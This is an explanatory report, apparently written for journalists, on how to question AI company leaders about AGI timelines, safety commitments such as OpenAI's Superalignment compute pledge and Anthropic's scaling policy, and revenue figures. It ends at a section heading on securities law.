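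Amodei's forecast looks more accurate when measured by AI's share of all new code. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) describes returning to the forecast after a year, expecting to laugh, and concluding instead that AI was probably writing more than 90% of all new lines of code in the world, largely because people were using it to make software that nobody would otherwise have written. It gives no count. If the conclusion is right, the forecast was at most about six months late by this measure, even though human programmers might have been writing as much code as before.

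### OpenAI's automated research intern

Altman's October 2025 post described internal goals, which aren't quite the same as forecasts. He warned that OpenAI might "totally fail" and gave no probability, but he volunteered two dates, which gave reporters something definite to ask about. Before the first date, a reporter for The Information asked Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, whether the company was making progress towards the AI intern. Brown said that for most tasks he would already choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern.

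On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "according to our measurements" it had reached its goal of building an AI research intern. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman's post had not defined the term, but it had described the intern as running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The September definition omits that detail.

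Much of OpenAI's evidence concerned how heavily its researchers used AI agents. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

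Success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, and found that success generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition also includes tasks of a few days, which matter most for deciding whether OpenAI met the goal, but the text of the announcement gives no comparable figure for them.

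No outsider verified the result. As Gear Live complained in *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026), OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the result and published its own assessment. To its credit, the company also published the unflattering intervention figure and warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its usage numbers.

The claim is probably true as OpenAI worded it, because the definition allows for plenty of human direction, which human interns need too. But it is hard to give OpenAI much credit for meeting a definition that appeared in the same document as the result. To avoid a repeat in March 2028, reporters could ask Altman now what an "automated AI researcher" must do without human help, and who outside OpenAI will decide whether it has done so.

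### Fixing the test in advance

Forecasters avoid such arguments by writing resolution criteria, which set out in advance how to determine whether a forecast came true. Good criteria specify an observable event, how to measure it, a deadline and who will judge the outcome.

AI Forecast Ledger has a good example of a prediction that could be checked without arguing over definitions. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano made a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Yudkowsky would be right if, by the 2025 contest, an AI built beforehand scored at or above the gold-medal cutoff under competition conditions. A Google DeepMind system then scored 35 out of 42, exactly the cutoff that year, so he was right.

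Amodei's code forecast could have had criteria like these:

"By 10 September 2025, AI will have written at least 90% of the lines of code that Anthropic's staff merged in the previous 30 days, according to a count that an outside evaluator has checked."

This is duller than what he said, and an interviewer could have drawn it out with perhaps two follow-up questions, "Whose code?" and "How would we know?"

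AGI is harder to define. Legg's definition of minimal AGI doesn't specify which tasks count, how many the system may fail or who tests it. Hassabis has proposed the Einstein Test, in which developers train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This test is much clearer than most because a physicist could judge the result. It also requires much more than most definitions of AGI do, since almost no human could pass it. Someone would also have to train a model for the test and keep later physics out of its data.

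### Scoring a forecast

Once a forecast has a probability and clear criteria, anyone can score it. The usual method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score runs from 0, for a forecaster who was certain and right, to 1, for one who was certain and wrong.

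Legg's 65% for minimal AGI before 2028 can therefore end in one of two ways:

- If minimal AGI arrives in time, the score is (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225.
- If it doesn't, the score is (0.65 − 0)² = 0.4225.

A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so Legg took a risk by going higher. Compared with 50%, his new forecast improves his score by 0.1275 if he is right and worsens it by 0.1725 if he is wrong. It improves his expected score only if the true chance is above 57.5%.

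The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who states a probability of p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q. If Legg believes the chance is 65% but had announced 90% to get attention, he would have expected a worse score, 0.29 instead of 0.2275. This helps when people suspect leaders of exaggerating, but only if somebody keeps score and the leaders care about the result.

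We can learn little about a forecaster from a single score. Someone who gives events a 65% chance should expect to be wrong about a third of the time, so a miss at the end of 2027 wouldn't show that Legg's judgement was bad. Forecasting researchers look at many questions together. Open Philanthropy (2023), for example, published an analysis of 111 AI questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, 69 of which had clear answers by then. No AI company leader has made close to 69 numerical forecasts.

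### Forecasts that nobody can score

A forecast needs a probability to be given a Brier score. Amodei introduced his code forecast with "I think". If that meant 55%, his score is 0.3025, and if it meant 90%, it is 0.81, which is far worse. Redwood suggested that Amodei was about 65% confident that it would happen within six months, because a range of three to six months puts the even-odds point at about four and a half. That gives a score of 0.4225, but the 65% is Redwood's guess about what Amodei thought. A forecast that something "may" happen is even harder to score, because it is compatible with either outcome.

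Without a definition there is no o. Altman has said that AGI will probably arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Whether he turns out to be right could depend on whose definition people use. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, set several side by side:

- OpenAI's charter requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
- Google DeepMind requires AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.
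- Suleyman, at Microsoft, has described AGI as the point at which AI can match humans at all tasks.

Each of these definitions of AGI leaves open whether "humans" means average people or the best experts. Some people say AGI has already arrived. Musk argued in a lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4, a model from 2023, was a form of it, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that in one sense current models qualify. Leaked documents showed that Microsoft and OpenAI had once tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. This test has little to do with intelligence, but it can be checked against OpenAI's financial records.

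Money can also affect which definition of AGI a company prefers. Fletcher and Khan note that declaring AGI had contractual consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, which gave both companies reasons to care about the timing. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, called AGI "a term of hype" and proposed his own test. He has a point about the word, but interviewers can still ask leaders who use it what they mean.

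Some forecasts are defined in a way that no test could confirm. In 2025 Suleyman said that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to act over "infinitely long time horizons", but a test of that ability would never end.

### Are short timelines hype?

AI companies need enormous amounts of money, and investors are more likely to provide it if they think AGI is close. In March 2025, Gary Marcus wrote that a sceptic might ask whether Amodei keeps hinting that AGI is two or three years away in order to drive up Anthropic's valuation. Marcus had two main pieces of evidence for this suspicion.

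One criticism was that the date kept moving. In August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei about "something kind of human level". Amodei replied that in two or three years a model could seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour. By early 2025 he was mostly talking about 2026 or 2027. Marcus treats the 2023 remark as a failed forecast of AGI, but Amodei had described a lower standard, which chatbots arguably met on time. Marcus is more convincing when he says that listeners would have come away expecting AGI, and Amodei did little to correct that impression.

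The other was Anthropic's job listings, which advertised for many software engineers while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would soon write nearly all code. This is weaker evidence than it seems. In the same answer, Amodei said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the design decisions and check security, so a company that believed him would still need engineers for a while.

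*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a more general theory. Ordinary hype makes promises that soon come due and disappoint people. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some vague point in the future, so nobody can check the promise now, and it continues to attract attention and investment. A vague promise is also easier to revise. Everyone can see when a drug company fails to deliver a better insulin, but a company that promises AGI can redefine the term.

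The theory fits the undefined forecasts in the table well but the others badly. Someone who only wanted to keep investors excited would have little reason to say "three to six months" about something as countable as code, or to name September 2026. Belsunces Gonçalves also starts from the premise that AGI may not be technically feasible, which has become harder to defend since 2025. The paper is theoretical and draws on the leaders' statements, so it can show how vague promises might help companies raise money, but not that the leaders don't believe those promises.

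Some evidence suggests that company leaders are sincere. The best example is Legg's forecast, which he made before he had a company to promote and has barely changed in 17 years. The leaders' predictions have also been more accurate than their critics expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had predicted. He found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else was too pessimistic, especially the general public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in predicting world events. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders say will happen in six months happens in six to eighteen.

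Other forecasts were far too slow. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median answer was that AI wouldn't solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd says he was too slow as well. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

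Todd asks how far off people's forecasts were, while AI Forecast Ledger checks whether forecasts came true on time. Only one of the five forecasts the Ledger has settled came true, and Amodei's, Altman's and Musk's were all among the misses. These results don't necessarily contradict Todd, because the Ledger deliberately picks the loudest predictions and counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss. Todd's question is usually more useful for planning a career or a law, and the Ledger's for deciding whether a leader kept their word about a date.

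Todd's result is also limited, because people who always predict fast progress will look accurate in any period when progress is fast. A year of slow progress would be a better test of the leaders' judgement, but there hasn't been one recently.

The other argument for taking the leaders seriously is that outsiders have come to agree with them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. Previously, even the author with the earliest date had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. *"I was seriously wrong"* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that another group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

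Neither group sells AI models, so the valuation motive doesn't apply to them, but they aren't fully independent of the companies. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, and outsiders get much of their information about this from the labs. If the labs' figures were misleading, the outside forecasts could be wrong in the same direction.

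The leaders probably believe roughly what they say, and they also benefit from saying it. It is hard to tell from outside whether belief or self-interest drives a forecast, and an interviewer who asks "Are you just hyping this?" will get a denial either way. The motive matters most when a forecast can't be scored, because we then have only the leader's word. If a forecast has clear criteria and a date, we can judge it without knowing why anyone made it.

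### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Many of the shortest timelines assume that AI will accelerate its own development, which can already be partly checked. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One recent model was above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

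This deserves some weight because a company trying to excite investors would say the opposite, although the statement might also reassure regulators. It counts more against the AI Futures Project's dates, which depend on progress accelerating, than against Hassabis's, because steady progress could still produce AGI in two or three years if the models are already close.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests the opposite. In a November 2026 assessment cited by Pistillo and colleagues, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the company's internal AI systems were likely contributing. The two companies may really differ, or they may be measuring different things. Pistillo and colleagues complain that each company reports on the automation of its research voluntarily,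 sporadically and with its own metrics.

Google DeepMind's position has also become less clear. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the company's daily operations when Hassabis stepped down in August. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Something may have changed after October, or he may have been using the term loosely. To find out, an interviewer could ask him whether the capability index has risen above its old trend since the October report, and by how much.

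## Questions about safety commitments

Safety commitments should be easier to judge than AGI timelines, because a company can decide whether to keep a promise but can't control when AGI arrives. In practice, companies often word their commitments so loosely that it is hard to say what would break them. Questioners can still check some of them by starting from the exact wording.

### Turning a promise into a question

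Researchers have looked most closely at the promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed eight voluntary commitments that July. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish safety reports and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The White House set no penalties and created no way to monitor compliance.

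In August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues published the first comprehensive check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* For each promise, they decided what conduct would satisfy its wording and looked for public evidence of that conduct. A reporter can then ask the company about whatever is missing.

For example, the companies promised that their safety reports would include "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people attack a model to find out how it fails. The researchers gave a company the point if it had published the results of such testing. This is how two companies did:

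| Step | Amazon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Public evidence | A report on its Nova models describes several kinds of red-teaming but not the results | A report on Claude 3.5 includes red-teaming results |
| Score on this item | 0 | 1 |
| Score on all seven public-reporting items | 6 | 7 |
| Possible follow-up question | What did the red-teamers find, and did it change the release? | Which results did you leave out? |

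Amazon's report describes so much testing that a casual reader could easily think the company had kept its promise. Only five of the 16 companies got this point, and Google was not one of them.

Companies' own claims of compliance also need checking. Salesforce, for instance, cited a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws, but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta said it had kept its promise to share safety information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public.

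### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored each company using only what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% or 23%, depending on how one treats Palantir, which Wang and colleagues scored inconsistently.

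A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures private. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 76% of the time. They attributed many of the disagreements to vague wording, such as a promise to work on "protecting children".

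The scoring also gave companies that don't make audio or images full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, so four of Anthropic's 24 points were for content it doesn't produce. The study couldn't show whether the promises changed how companies behaved.

The scores are therefore most useful as a list of things to ask about. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had already questioned the first seven companies a year after they signed their commitments, and six replied. She found evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public.

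### The frameworks promised at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks a company tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Ten of them were among the original 16, and the other two were Magic and Nvidia.

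Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the quality of all twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot just by copying each other. It may still be unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage.

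Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most said only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. An interviewer could therefore ask, "What test result would make you pause, and who would decide?"

The ratings cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But the documents matter more now that California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes in its comparison of national rules.

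### Are companies becoming less open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose, whether or not they promised to disclose it. Its 100 items range from training data to how people use the finished model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025.

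The two figures aren't directly comparable, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that openness collapsed. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also added companies that turned out to be very secretive, such as xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each. Only seven companies prepared their own reports, compared with 14 in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). The researchers had to search for public information on the other six themselves.

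Among companies in both editions, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Anthropic and Mistral stopped submitting reports, which may explain some of their losses. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI submitted reports in both years and faced the same new items, but Amazon and Google hardly fell. Meta, at least, probably did become less open, although the new items may have suited it badly.

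The clearest evidence comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published how much computing power and energy it used to train its model, and how much carbon the training emitted. It did not publish these figures in 2025, even though it was among the three highest scorers.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also says that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before. This looks like the same finding from the same university, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

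The most useful results for interviewers may be the items on which nearly every company scored zero. For example, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities. A model trained on the test questions can get a misleadingly high score, so interviewers can ask about this overlap when an executive boasts about a test result.

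### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on the problem over four years. Compute means computing power, which AI researchers need for experiments and OpenAI also needs to train and run its products.

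The pledge included a number, a deadline and a fixed base, which was the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. These details made it look unusually easy to check, but OpenAI didn't specify how quickly it would provide the computing power or how much would go to the new team.

OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, in May 2024, when its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20%. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI didn't respond to his request for comment.

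Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike had already written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the rest in the fourth.

That July, five senators, including Brian Schatz, asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. They also asked what steps it was taking if so, and what percentage it was devoting to safety research if not. The question was well designed because a full answer required facts whether OpenAI said yes or no.

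OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise, but it described the promise differently. The table compares the original promise with the company's letter, as reported by BNN Bloomberg (2024), and with a post Sam Altman made the next day, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

| Date | Statement | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | Announcement | 20% of the compute secured to date, over four years | "Solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" |
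| 31 July 2024 | Letter to senators | 20% of computing resources, over multiple years | Safety-related research |
| 1 August 2024 | Altman's post | "At least 20% of the computing resources" | "Safety efforts across the entire company" |

OpenAI also denied that it had promised the computing power to one team. The announcement partly supports this, because it said that "many teams" would contribute. But it also said that the new team's work would be in addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. Under Altman's version, the company could count that existing work and meet the pledge without doing anything new.

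In April 2026 The New Yorker published more evidence, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said the team got 1–2% of the company's compute. A researcher said most of this was on the oldest and worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work.

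The 1–2% isn't directly comparable with the 20%, because the pledge was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 and its total was growing. OpenAI could therefore dispute the comparison, but Murati's remark is harder to explain away if the report is accurate.

It seems very likely that the team didn't get what its members thought OpenAI had promised. Whether OpenAI has broken the literal pledge is less certain, partly because the four years don't end until July 2027. A reporter could ask the company now how much compute it had secured by 5 July 2023, how much of that it has since spent on controlling superintelligence, and which projects it counts.

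### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "release"

Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available on 25 March 2025, and within days anyone could use it for free. It did so without publishing a model card, also called a system card, even though it had promised the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports for "all new significant model public releases".

Google explained that the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April, with more detail on tests for dangerous abilities.

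In August, 60 British members of Parliament and peers accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, they asked Google DeepMind to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. They also asked for a timetable for future safety reports, the names of the outside bodies that tested each model, and the dates of the tests.

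Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was among its outside testers. But it told Time magazine that it had given the institute the model only after the March release.

Google and the legislators agreed about the dates. The first model card was three weeks late by the legislators' definition but two months early by Google's, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did not become generally available until June 2025.

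The legislators' definition makes more sense for safety, because a model can cause harm as soon as people can use it, whatever the company calls the release. Google could reasonably argue that a limited trial helps it find problems before a full launch, but that argument is weaker here because the trial was open to the public. The letter had no legal force, and Google didn't adopt the definition in its reply. Reporters can avoid the same dispute next time by asking before a launch, "Will you publish the safety report on the first day the public can use the model?"

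### When companies rewrite their promises

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Stelling and colleagues found that some safety frameworks had become weaker over time without a clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat if the company doesn't publish a list of changes with reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic did give reasons for their most important revisions.

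OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk under the framework, saying it would handle the problem through its usage rules and other policies.

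Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. The third version of the policy dropped this as a firm unilateral commitment. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public risk reports and a published list of safety goals.

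Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense when competitors were racing ahead. The company also cited a political climate that had turned against regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

The argument about competitors is serious, because if only the most careful company pauses, less careful ones may take the lead and the world may be no safer. But competition was foreseeable, and a commitment is meant to bind a company when keeping it becomes difficult. Every company may also relax its rules because the others have, a concern Stelling and colleagues raise about frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors.

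The public may learn more from the new reports than it did from the old policy. But under a pause rule, questioners could simply ask whether the model had crossed the line and whether the company had stopped. With a more flexible policy, they have to ask what would now make the company stop, and compare the answer with older versions of the policy. Saved copies of those versions are useful for this.

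### Does scoring reward paperwork?

All three scoring projects judge companies by their documents, so a company could improve its scores by hiring better writers. Some evidence supports this objection. After companies received their provisional scores on the transparency index, they clarified or corrected their disclosures, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. Companies that prepared their own reports also scored considerably higher. IBM came first with 95, mainly because it disclosed so much, which is weak evidence that its models are safer than other companies'.

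OpenAI scored highest in the White House study, seven months after Kahn reported that the company had deprived its own safety team of computing power. The 20% pledge wasn't one of the White House commitments, but the study couldn't have used his reporting anyway, because it excluded news articles and leaks. Wang and colleagues excluded them for fairness, so that each company would control its own score. As a result, evidence a company would prefer to hide can't lower its score.

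Disclosure is useful even if it doesn't prove that a company is safe. It gives questioners claims that an employee or a regulator can contradict. It also makes it harder for other companies to say that disclosure is impossible. For every scored item on the security of model weights, for example, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably say more without helping anyone steal the weights.

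A low score is therefore a good reason to question a company, but companies with high scores still warrant questions. Finding out whether a company does what its documents describe requires inside access, so the promises Amodei and Altman made in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-level access are very important.

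## Questions about revenue, spending and product claims

Commercial claims should be easier to check than promises about safety, but even the word "revenue" has caused disputes.

### Annualised revenue

AI companies usually quote annualised revenue, also called a run rate. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*, define it as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. This is a reasonable measure for a fast-growing company, because last year's total is soon out of date, but it gives a much higher figure than the company has earned.

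Suppose a company's monthly revenue is $1 billion in January and grows by $100 million each month, reaching $2.1 billion in December. Its revenue for the year is $18.6 billion, but its annualised revenue in December is 12 × $2.1 billion, or $25.2 billion. Both figures are correct, and an executive can choose which to quote.

Journalists sometimes confuse annualised revenue with total revenue for the year. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue would soon top $40 billion, according to Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026). Gizmodo, apparently describing the same report, wrote that OpenAI would generate about $40 billion "in total this year".

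### Gross and net sales

OpenAI and Anthropic also count some sales differently. Both sell partly through cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon, which keep a share of what the customer pays. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that Anthropic records the customer's whole payment as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross reporting. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which is called net reporting.

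Here is how each method treats a $100 sale if the provider keeps $20 and the AI company has $60 of other costs. The $20 and $60 are invented.

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Provider's cut, recorded as an expense | $20 | – |
| Other costs | $60 | $60 |
| Profit | $20 | $20 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 20% | 25% |

The two companies earn the same amount, but the one that reports gross revenue looks bigger, while the other looks more profitable because it reports net. US accounting rules allow both methods, and the choice depends on the company's role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

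### How OpenAI's $70 billion became $50 billion

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of July. The sources were anonymous, and Axios couldn't find out what OpenAI was spending. Other outlets repeated the figure. Nine days after the *Scoop* report, the Financial Times reported that annualised revenue had been approaching $50 billion at the end of September.

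Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, collected the explanations, which don't fit together well:

- The Financial Times said that OpenAI's investors had been trying to produce a figure they could compare directly with Anthropic's. Axios gave a similar account, in which someone had "grossed up" OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's method.
- The Information traced the reports to one unnamed investor's estimate. The investor made it after Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.
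- Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the $70 billion figure to investors at a separate event, while a source told CNN that it hadn't come from OpenAI.

If gross reporting explained the whole difference, cloud providers would have to be keeping about $20 billion a year from sales of OpenAI's products. That seems like a lot when OpenAI's own revenue is $50 billion. The Information's account suggests a simpler explanation, that the investor may have mistakenly added 70% to a figure that already included much of the growth. Bloomberg and The Information had already reported a run rate of more than $40 billion for mid-August, and adding 70% to $40 billion gives $68 billion. No outlet has reported that the investor did this, so it is only a guess.

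OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and The Information reported that the company did not dispute the earlier figures. The higher number made OpenAI look better while it was raising money.

The $50 billion figure is consistent with later reporting. If the run rate grew 70% over the quarter and ended at $50 billion, it started at about $29 billion and averaged about $40 billion, which implies roughly $10 billion of revenue in three months. In November, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

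The day after the Financial Times story, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. In December, Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November. OpenAI would need to increase its run rate by 40% in a month to meet its forecast.

The table shows how OpenAI's annualised revenue figures became public. The figures for late 2025 and February 2026 come from LexisNexis' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025* and Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026).

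| Period | Annualised revenue | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $1.6 billion | The Information |
| Mid-2024 | $3.4 billion | Altman, speaking to staff |
| End of 2025 | More than $20 billion | Friar, in a blog post |
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | An anonymous source |
| End of February 2026 | More than $25 billion | An anonymous source; Reuters could not verify it |
| Mid-August 2026 | More than $40 billion | Bloomberg and The Information |
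| September 2026, first report | Nearly $70 billion | Anonymous sources |
| End of September 2026, second report | Nearly $50 billion | OpenAI, speaking to investors, according to The Information |
| End of November 2026 | About $50 billion | The Wall Street Journal |

A person with knowledge of the August figure later told The Information that it included money from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, even though OpenAI had stopped receiving that money around April.

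### OpenAI's spending commitments

At the end of October 2025, the investor Brad Gerstner, whose firm owned OpenAI shares, interviewed Altman on his podcast. He asked how a company with $13 billion in revenue could make $1.4 trillion in spending commitments. Altman replied that OpenAI had well over $13 billion in revenue and added, "if you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer." He said OpenAI was betting on steep growth. When Gerstner mentioned revenue of $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Altman suggested 2027 as the date instead.

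Later reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, so Gerstner's figure was right for the full year. Altman was also right if he meant annualised revenue. A good follow-up would have been to ask whether Altman meant revenue for the year or annualised revenue, and when the $1.4 trillion was due.

On 5 November Friar told a Wall Street Journal conference that OpenAI hoped banks, private equity and perhaps governments would help finance its computing power. She described the government's part as "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Under such a guarantee, taxpayers would cover lenders' losses if OpenAI couldn't pay. Within hours she wrote on LinkedIn that the word "backstop" had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking one for its infrastructure commitments. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for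 AI.

In a long post the next day, Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He also said that the company expected to end 2025 with more than $20 billion in annualised revenue and to reach hundreds of billions by 2030, and that the $1.4 trillion covered about eight years. Gerstner got almost no figures when he asked his question, but OpenAI publicly answered much of it after Friar's slip.

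The answer was still incomplete. Spread evenly over eight years, $1.4 trillion is $175 billion a year, almost nine times the revenue Altman expected to have at the end of 2025. The denial was also narrow. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. A reporter who asked only about guarantees would have missed that the company had asked the government to extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI data centres, in a letter to the White House the week before Friar spoke.

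Friar wrote in a January blog post that OpenAI had met the revenue forecast for the end of 2025. She also said its computing capacity had grown from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in a year. Semafor's *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (2026) put the spending commitments that OpenAI made in 2025 at $600 billion, less than half of Altman's total, though the two figures may cover different periods or kinds of deal. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was aiming for $280 billion in revenue by 2030 to justify its spending.

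### What securities law lets leaders say

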